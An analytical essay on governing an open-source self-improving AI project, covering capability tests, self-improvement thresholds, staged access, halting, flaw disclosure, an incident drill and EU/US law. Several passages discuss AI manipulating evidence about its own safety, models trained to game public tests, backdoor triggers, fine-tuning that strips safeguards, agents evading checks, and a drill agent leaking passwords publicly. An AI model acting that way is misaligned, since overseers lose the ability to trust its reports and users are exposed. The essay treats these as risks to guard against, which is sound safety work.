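Test results are already a little out of date when they arrive. Suppose the longest research task that the agents can reliably finish alone doubles in length every four months. If the project tests every three months and each round takes a month, that length can double between the start of one round and the end of the next. The project should therefore act well before the ability reaches a dangerous level:

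working limit = danger level / 2^((interval + testing time) / doubling time)

If 80-hour tasks would be dangerous, the working limit is 40 hours. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to two months, the limit should drop to 20 hours. Anthropic once wanted its tests to allow for a sixfold margin, but wrote in 2024 that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

People who didn't build a version should also test it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the safety document for Anthropic's November models, which covers the company's biology and computer security tests and an outside report by METR on the models' capabilities. An open project can let anyone test ordinary abilities, but only a small vetted group should test for weapons knowledge, because the questions and correct answers can themselves be dangerous.

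AI tools will probably do much of the testing. Anthropic warns that an AI able to automate AI research might also be able to manipulate evidence about its own safety. At least one group of testers should therefore use tools that the seed AI did not help make.

### Public, hidden and freshly written tests

An open project would want to publish its tests so that anyone can look for mistakes and repeat the results. But contributors can train a model to pass public tests, and even if nobody does so deliberately, the questions may end up in the web pages used to train the model.

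| Test | Advantage | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can check and repeat it | Contributors can train on it | Everyday development |
| Hidden, held by outsiders | Contributors can't easily train on it | Few people can spot its mistakes, and questions may leak | Decisions about access |
| Freshly written | Nobody can have trained on it | It takes experts' time, and may be harder or easier than the last one | Checking the other results |

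Inspection does find faults. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. Models could answer some questions by exploiting shortcuts, so the researchers also made a version that was harder to pass without that knowledge.

Open projects can keep test questions secret more easily than closed ones. When a company won't share its weights, outsiders have to send their questions to the company's machines, where staff could record them. An open project can give testers the weights, so the questions never have to leave the testers' machines. Testers can also publish a hash of their questions before the test, then release the questions once they stop using them. People can then confirm that nobody changed the test after seeing the results, although they will find any mistakes in it too late to affect the decision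 it informed.

Fresh tests can reveal whether a model has trained on the public ones. Suppose a new version refuses improper requests in 92 percent of 500 public cases but in only 78 percent of 200 fresh ones. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about six points. The fresh cases may be harder, so the testers also give both sets to an older version, which finished training before the public cases existed. If the older version scores 80 percent on both sets, the new version has probably learned the public test, and its real behaviour has hardly changed.

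### Where routine development ends

The project also needs to know when its system's self-improvement calls for more caution. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is trying to establish thresholds and monitoring for this through its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The institute expects recursive self-improvement to come through many compounding steps, and says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

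In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model can be inside or outside a self-improvement loop, depending on what people connect it to.

To apply the institute's definition, a project needs to check whether the system's own changes make it more capable and whether the changed system then makes the next improvement. Karpathy's autoresearch meets neither condition, because its agent improves a different model. OpenAI's work is harder to classify. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an employee's account that the company has largely automated the training of experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. Scribner describes recursive self-improvement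 as happening without human guidance, which would exclude this work. Under the institute's definition, it would count if the resulting models then ran the next experiments.

A system can meet both conditions and still improve slowly. To see whether the process is feeding itself, the project can measure how much each version gains from the same amount of computing and human work, and divide each gain by the one before:

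*ρ* = latest gain / previous gain

If the first gain is 10 points and *ρ* stays at 0.8, the total gain can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points, but there is no such limit if *ρ* stays at 1 or above. The project needs a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task the agents can finish, because gains on a percentage score must shrink as it approaches 100. It should also look at several versions together, since one version that does well by chance can distort the ratio.

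### One company's threshold

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version of its policy as the latest in December. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

- It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

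Anthropic uses "twice the rate" to mean two years' progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which together are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so one year at the doubled rate would have to bring the same. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic reworded the policy in April to make the difference clear.

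METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, which is close to this threshold. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so the company could be far below the threshold or well past it.

Anthropic had similar trouble in February with an earlier version of the threshold. It decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. An open project should be at least as cautious and treat an unclear result as if the system had crossed the limit.

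Anthropic's first condition doesn't suit volunteers, because they aren't a fixed staff to replace. The second could give a false alarm if a thousand people joined or somebody donated a lot of chips. A volunteer project could instead have its agents work alone for a month on a copy of the system, then compare their gain with what people and agents achieved together using the same amount of computing. If the agents alone achieved half as much, they would score 50 percent for independence.

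### Four stages of access

A project could use that measure to restrict access in stages. The limits here are only examples.

| Stage | What outsiders can use | When the project moves on |
|---|---|---|
| All work public | Code, weights, data and results | Independence reaches 25 percent, or the model has dangerous knowledge |
| Code public, weights held back | Code, and the model through a website with safeguards | Independence reaches 50 percent |
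| Vetted access | Approved researchers use the model on the project's machines; new self-improvement code stays private | Independence reaches 100 percent, progress doubles, or the agent evades a check |
| Halt | Safety findings and the reasons for stopping | It restarts only if outside testers agree that it has met conditions set in advance |

Companies already offer different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model offered under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on computer security and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. This works only while the company keeps the weights private, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards.

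Before anyone knows how the next version will score, the project should write down its limits, how it will measure versions against them, who decides, and what happens if a version exceeds them. Otherwise, people who want to release a popular version will argue that the limit was always too low. Any later change to a limit should require the agreement of the people in charge of testing, followed by a waiting period.

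Developers may not keep to the limits they write down. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it couldn't commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It kept some commitments that apply only if its competitors do the same, and said it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

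That argument may be sound, but nobody can be sure a company will pause if the pause depends on what its competitors do. An open project is in a harder position, because its competitors could include forks of its own latest version.

### Whether volunteers would accept closure

Nobody has tried to close a seed AI project partway through, so there is no direct evidence of how contributors would react. Many would have joined because the work was open, and might feel that the maintainers had made their unpaid work private. In Debian's much less serious dispute over system software, some people left and started a fork.

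Contributors would probably accept closure more readily if they had agreed to the rule when they joined. People who couldn't accept it would then leave early, while the system was still weak. The project could also keep publishing its safety methods, let long-standing contributors apply for vetted access, and have outsiders review the closure every six months. Even so, if 2 percent of 1,000 contributors refused, those 20 people would be enough to start a fork.

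People who wanted to fork the project could legally and easily copy the last public version. Their main obstacles would be a lack of computing power and not knowing what the project had learned since it stopped publishing. If the fork improves a quarter as fast as the original project, in a year it will get as far beyond the last public version as the project would have in three months. To be safe from the fork for a year, the project has to stop publishing at least three months before it expects to reach a dangerous version.

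That margin is too small if the fork finds a rich sponsor or if others reach the same point on their own. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that models with published weights tended to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Withholding weights can therefore allow more time for safety work, but perhaps not much.

### Safeguards that survive further training

A project could publish weights more safely if nobody could remove the safeguards in them. Developers usually add these safeguards near the end of training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues report that people could consistently undo existing safeguards with at most several hundred steps of further training.

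Researchers tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of AI models from the start by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training text. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens. One filter dropped any document with at least two words from a blocklist, which removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. Another sent some of those documents to a small AI model that judged whether they were a problem. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tests.

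The filtered models still contained little knowledge of the removed subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about it. They were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the original training text, so a determined group with more computing power might still restore the missing knowledge.

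The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with search.

Filtering training data is less suitable for a seed AI than for an ordinary model. A seed AI may search the web and choose what it learns from, so the project would have to filter everything each new version uses. The project also can't filter out AI research, because the system needs that knowledge to do its job. Even a model that knows nothing about weapons may still deceive people or evade its limits.

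### Three ways to stop

"Stop the AI" could mean three different things, and the project needs to prepare for each of them.

| Action | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier official version | New users getting the bad version | Agents already running it, and other people's copies |
| Switch off the project's machines | Its own training runs and agents | Volunteers' machines, and jobs the agents started elsewhere |
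| Recall every copy | Nothing, if the weights are public | Every copy whose owner wants to keep it |

The project can quickly restore an earlier version if it has kept one, but the agents have to restart before the change takes effect. To switch everything off, the project needs an up-to-date list of its machines, accounts and running jobs. It can cancel the access keys of volunteers' machines to stop them from sending in work, but it can't turn those machines off.

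The project cannot recall weights once it has published them. It can ask people to delete them and persuade websites to stop hosting them, but it will never know whether someone still has a copy. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw a model from all its customers at once, provided nobody has stolen the weights. This is the clearest safety advantage of private weights, and the project gives it up permanently for each version it publishes.

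### When a repair reveals the flaw

After stopping the system, the project has to repair it, but publishing the repair can help attackers. Anyone who compares the new code with the old can see what was wrong, then attack people who haven't updated. Attacks on WordPress, a program for building websites, began about 90 minutes after its developers published an emergency repair in July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

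The maintainers of PHP, which about 70 percent of websites use, had a similar problem that October. Two flaws could let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. A developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, partly because nobody had yet shown that an attack was possible. Outside researchers did so on 11 August 2026, and the team spent the next ten weeks preparing the release. It has since begun moving to majority decisions.

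PHP's maintainers publish source code, which other organisations turn into the software that people install. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) explains that these distributors got the fix early so that users could update as soon as the flaws became public. Everyone was supposed to keep the flaws secret until Thursday 22 October.

Details leaked on the Tuesday. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) attributes the leak to several people. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that one forum user hadn't known about the restrictions. The maintainers brought the release forward to Wednesday, but a distributor called Chainguard had published repaired versions more than six hours earlier.

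Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified its early repair. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports didn't hold up. However, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, with mass activity soon after the official release. The people deciding couldn't be certain whether attackers already knew about the flaws. If they did, waiting left users exposed for no benefit, but if not, Chainguard's early repair showed them where to look.

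Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says many operators spent that day finding out whether they used PHP at all and whether the fix had reached them. Much of the advice they found online was wrong. Daubois says the most repeated suggestion applied to only one of the two flaws, and that none of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the main temporary measure for the other. Still, by 30 October Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that people had largely averted mass hacking.

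A seed AI project can reduce the chance of a leak by sharing a secret with fewer organisations and for less time before making it public. If 50 organisations know a secret for three weeks and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in any week, the chance of at least one leak is 78 percent. With ten organisations and one week, it is 10 percent. But anyone who isn't told early gets no time to prepare, and people who run forks may see this as favouritism.

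A flaw in published weights is harder to disclose than one in code. If the project announces the phrase that triggers a backdoor, anyone can use it against every copy still running, but if the project says nothing, whoever planted the backdoor can keep using it. The best compromise is probably to tell everyone at once to stop using that version and offer a replacement, without revealing the phrase. The warning gives attackers a reason to search for the phrase, but they still have to find it.

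### An incident drill

A project can test its plans by rehearsing them. Suppose the seed AI has reached version 7, and its public code has 40 known forks. This version includes the two changes that are dangerous together, so its agent can both read private error logs and post public bug reports. The organisers put fake passwords in the logs of a test copy and connect it to an imitation of the public website. Everyone has agreed to take part, but only the organisers know when the drill will start.

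- **Hour 0.** A person playing a user finds a password in a bug report and writes to the project's private security address. The first person on duty is asleep, and the second reads the message after 25 minutes.
- **Hour 1.** One of the three people with the right to halt stops the agents and all merging for 24 hours. Of the 60 machines in the drill, 57 confirm that they have stopped. The other three belong to a volunteer whom nobody can reach, so the team cancels their access keys.
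- **Hour 3.** Before announcing anything, the team hides the agent's 1,900 bug reports, because an announcement would send people looking through them. It finds passwords in 31 of them and asks the owners to change them. Other people may have copied the reports, but a password is useless once its owner has changed it.
- **Hour 6.** The team saves the evidence and restores version 6, whose agent can do neither of the two things, but keeps it offline. The project's records show that version 7 has already written 12,000 training examples for version 8. The team quarantines them.
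- **Hour 12.** Two people write a repair in private. It removes passwords from the logs before the agent sees them, and requires a person to approve each public post. Someone else tests it. The team sends the repair to the maintainers of the eight largest forks, with the secrecy rules at the top of the message so that nobody can miss them.
- **Hour 20.** The organisers stage a leak. A forum post describes half of the flaw and recommends a setting that doesn't help. The team had planned to publish at hour 48, but now brings this forward to hour 24. It immediately posts a short notice that tells people to stop the agent from posting.
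- **Hour 24.** The team publishes the repair, with a command that shows whether it is working. One person's halt would expire now, so a second holder joins the first to extend it. Somebody also checks whether the law would require a report.
- **Hour 48.** Outside testers try the repaired version on fresh cases that combine private information with ways of publishing it. It passes, and a few agents restart under supervision.
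- **Hour 72.** Seven of the eight forks that got an early warning have installed the repair, as have 14 of the other 32. The project has no way to make the remaining 19 do so. Finding the owner of the three machines took nine hours, longer than any other single task, so from now on everyone who lends a machine has to give an emergency contact.

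## Assigning legal responsibility

The team in the drill had to check whether the law required a report, which is hard if nobody knows who would have to make it. A regulator knows whom to contact about a closed company's model because the company trains it, publishes it under its own name and employs most of the people who worked on it, whereas an open project may have thousands of contributors and no employees.

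### Who might be the developer

The flaw in the drill came from combining two harmless changes, one that let the agent read private logs and one that let it post in public. Suppose a maintainer merges both, volunteers' machines train the new version, a foundation publishes it, and a company deploys it. The agent then posts the passwords of the company's customers.

| Who | Reason to hold them responsible | Difficulty |
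|---|---|---|
| Authors of the changes | They know best what they wrote | Neither change did any harm alone |
| Maintainer | Could have refused the combination | May be an unpaid volunteer who relied on the project's tests |
| Foundation | Has money, records and an address | May not exist, and has no control over forks |
| Owners of the computers | The training depended on them | May not know what their machines were working on |
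| Company that deploys it | Chose what the agent could reach | Can't tell from the weights what the agent will do |

Most open-source licences disclaim any warranty. This protects contributors against many claims by users, but it doesn't bind a regulator or a customer who never accepted the licence.

Contributors can face more legal risk when a project has no foundation. In 2022 an American financial regulator sued Ooki DAO, an online group whose token holders voted on how to run a trading service. The regulator treated everyone who had voted as a member. The court accepted that the regulator could sue the group as an unincorporated association, and in 2023 ordered the group to pay about $640,000 and close its website. Contributors who vote on changes to a seed AI could face similar claims if no organisation takes legal responsibility for the project.

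Europe's rules on compensation put more of the burden on companies. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product. It exempts open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects. In the example, customers would therefore have a better claim against a company that sold them a product containing the agent than against the volunteers.

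### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, on the "provider". The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Offering a model for download can count as placing it on the market. The model can be free, but it must be supplied as part of some commercial activity, so a purely volunteer project might argue that the rules don't apply to it.

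For most open projects, the provider would be the body that publishes the official version, not the people who wrote parts of it or lent computers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though sometimes the consortium itself is. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A provider that releases its model openly has fewer duties, unless the model has "systemic risk", which roughly means that it is as capable as the most advanced models and could do widespread harm.

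| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documents to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
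| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The exemptions make sense when the published material provides much the same information as the paperwork. But publishing a model's weights doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon, so a potentially dangerous model needs testing whether it is open or not. The duty to protect weights from theft is harder to apply to a project that gives them away.

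To qualify for the exemptions, a project has to publish the model's weights, its design and information on how to use it. The licence must allow anyone to use, change and share the model. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify. A project that withheld its weights for safety, as in the staged plan described earlier, would therefore lose the exemptions and take on more paperwork.

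The Act presumes systemic risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk, but must meet the extra duties unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which could matter for a seed AI that became very capable with little computing power.

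Each round of self-improvement adds to the model's computing total. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further development by the original provider never creates a new model, so the computing it uses counts towards the existing model's total. The Act's recitals also count computing used to generate training data. Covenant-72B is a large model that a crowd trained over the internet. If a project used about that much computing for its first version and again for each round of improvement, it would cross the threshold in the 21st round of improvement.

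These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a volunteer project with no turnover could still be fined. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to meet the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications.

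### When a fork becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another provider's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. They then have to document only their own changes and any new training data. For Covenant-72B, a third is about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, which would take 100 good data-centre processors about 46 days.

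If nobody knows how much computing the original model took, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists substitute limits of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

This rule suits a company adapting a chatbot better than it suits a chain of forks. Suppose four groups each improve the previous group's version, and each uses 30 percent as much computing as the original. Together they have used more computing than the original did, but no group has exceeded the rule's limit alone. If the original project had done the same work, all of it would have counted towards the 10²⁵-operation threshold. The Commission could still designate the final model, but would then have to decide who its provider was.

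A fork can also remove a safeguard with very little computing, as O'Brien and colleagues reported. But the one-third figure is only a guide. According to BCLP, a modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing a safeguard might do that, but a regulator would have to argue this case by case.

### Stewards as a possible pattern

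The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices, includes a role designed for open-source projects, the open-source software steward. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) describes stewards as organisations that support projects without directly selling them. They may be foundations, other nonprofits or companies. The European Commission explains that the law applies only to open-source software supplied as part of a commercial activity. The law also exempts people who only contribute code to a project they aren't responsible for.

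Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, an open-source software steward must keep a documented security policy that helps developers build secure software and handle vulnerabilities, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). The steward must also cooperate with the authorities, who can order it to correct any breach of its duties. It doesn't have all the duties of a manufacturer and can't be fined under the Act. BCLP's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's obligations* (2026) reports that some of the Act has applied since September 2026 and the rest will apply from December 2027.

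A law on open AI projects could copy this arrangement. The steward of a seed AI would publish who may merge changes, alter the tests and halt the system. It would also record where data and models came from, report serious incidents, and stop the official version if a regulator ordered it to. Volunteers could then fix a bug or lend a computer without taking on the duties of an AI company, though anyone who knowingly planted a backdoor would still be responsible for it.

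The pattern has two weaknesses for a seed AI. First, a project can avoid having a steward by not setting up an organisation, so the law would have to require a steward before a large training run. Second, the Cyber Resilience Act can be lenient with stewards because a manufacturer usually sells the finished product and bears full responsibility for it, but a seed AI could do serious harm before any company sold it. Its steward would therefore need stricter duties than the Act imposes, possibly including fines, and fewer foundations might then be willing to take the role.

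### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A foundation that ran a large enough project would still have to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law's definition of a developer doesn't make clear whether it includes volunteers who each train part of the model.

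Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could override both laws (federal pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), Republicans made a second, last-minute attempt that November to add pre-emption to a defence bill. That also failed, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a challenged law stands until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), Congress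 had still done little about AI by September 2026.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill sent to committee in September 2025, defines developers much more broadly than the EU does. Its text on Congress.wiki covers anyone who designs, codes, owns or substantially modifies an advanced AI system, and treats an open-source release as deployment. Taken literally, this could include a volunteer who wrote one function. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers who broke its rules would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

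### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would go much further. It had not become law by early December, and Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains, or that would be able to wipe out humanity or take away its power by a plan of its own. Developers would also have to stop working on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies building advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. A project with no legal organisation might be unable to apply for one.

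The most relevant part of the proposed superintelligence ban for a seed AI is its list of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

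A working seed AI would have at least two of these traits by design, so an open project to build one would almost certainly fall under the ban, even if it used little computing. "Possess" could cover everyone with a copy of the weights, and "fund" could cover donors. Some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. A volunteer who didn't know what their machine was training would probably not be reckless, but one who ignored the project's published test results might be.

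Publishing weights could bring even a weaker system under the ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, describes the ban as covering any AI that someone could easily modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Anyone who has a model's weights can modify it.

Sanders argued that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their systems more advanced. Casar said that no other industry sets its own rules based on how much risk it will accept. That complaint has some support, since Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause when it rewrote its safety policy. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't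 be playing such games".

Reason objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, even if they have caused no harm. The bill would define a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it never defines recursive self-improvement. Its sponsors said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which implies that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This criticism is persuasive. Even a coding agent running Karpathy's autoresearch might fall under the ban, although the small model it improves is harmless.

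Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, supported a federal AI agency and accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary, but in Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he opposed a permanent ban by one country. Some people in the technology industry also told Casar they objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause wouldn't depend on them. An open project could move its official version abroad or become anonymous, as Yudkowsky planned to do if a government banned AI research. A large company would find that much harder, so a ban in one country might stop only the developers that regulators can most easily inspect.

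In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and hoped that some Republicans would support it. The bill would not affect most other AI, but a seed AI project would be its most obvious target. Its drafters would have to decide whether a system still counts as improving itself if a person approves each change. If it doesn't, a project could escape the ban by adding a routine approval step.

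### Counting a crowd's computing

Several of these rules depend on how many operations went into training. The usual estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. For Covenant-72B this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³.

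Suppose a larger crowd lends 10,000 processors, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁸ a second.

| Operations | Where the figure applies | Covenant-72B's total compared with it | Time for 10,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guide to what counts as a general-purpose model | 4.8 times as much | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk; proposed US pause | About a twentieth | 29 days |
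| 10²⁶ | SB 53, the RAISE Act and the 2025 Senate bill | About a two-hundredth | 289 days |

That speed requires an efficiently run data-centre chip costing tens of thousands of dollars. With processors a tenth as fast, the crowd would need 289 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, before any delay from slow home connections.

The imagined crowd would need 1,250 participants with at least eight chips each. Covenant-72B, the largest run of its kind up to March 2026, averaged about 24 such participants at a time. For now, regulators have more reason to worry about companies with tens of thousands of chips in one place. But joining a crowd takes less planning than building a data centre, so the rules should be ready before a much larger run begins.

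A regulator can find a large data centre from its chip purchases, planning applications and electricity use. A volunteer's processor uses about as much power as a small electric heater, so the regulator would hardly notice 10,000 of them training a model in different buildings. An open project has to advertise for volunteers, though, and may publish its progress as it trains. A private fork that recruited by invitation would be much harder to find.

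Public logs help in counting operations, but they can leave a lot out. In a typical round, Covenant-72B used updates from about 17 of the 24 participants who sent them. If the official token count omits the unused updates, the machines did about 1.4 times as much computing as the formula gives. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's distributed run, an inspector who measured only the company's trusted machines would have missed about 80 percent of the work. Operations are even harder to count for combined systems. If a project joined 32 models that had each used as much computing as Covenant-72B, their total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, although each model was far below the EU figure. It is unclear whether they would count as one model.

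An order to halt a project is most likely to work if it goes to whoever controls something the crowd needs, such as the official weights, the accounts that admit new machines, or the payments. Most large projects so far have had such a point of control. For example, one foundation holds the three keys that control upgrades to the Bittensor network, and INTELLECT-2 depended on its developer's trusted machines. Without one, the regulator has to approach the machines' owners one at a time, many of them in other countries. Even if half of the owners switched off their machines at the start, the other half could reach 10²⁵ operations in 58 days.

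Lawmakers could make all three tasks easier by requiring any project that plans to cross a threshold to name a responsible organisation first. That organisation would keep a signed record of all the computing, including discarded work, and before the full run began it would show that it could cut off every machine. People determined to hide would ignore the rule, but most open projects could follow it fairly easily because they already need the same records to pay contributors and trace bad updates.
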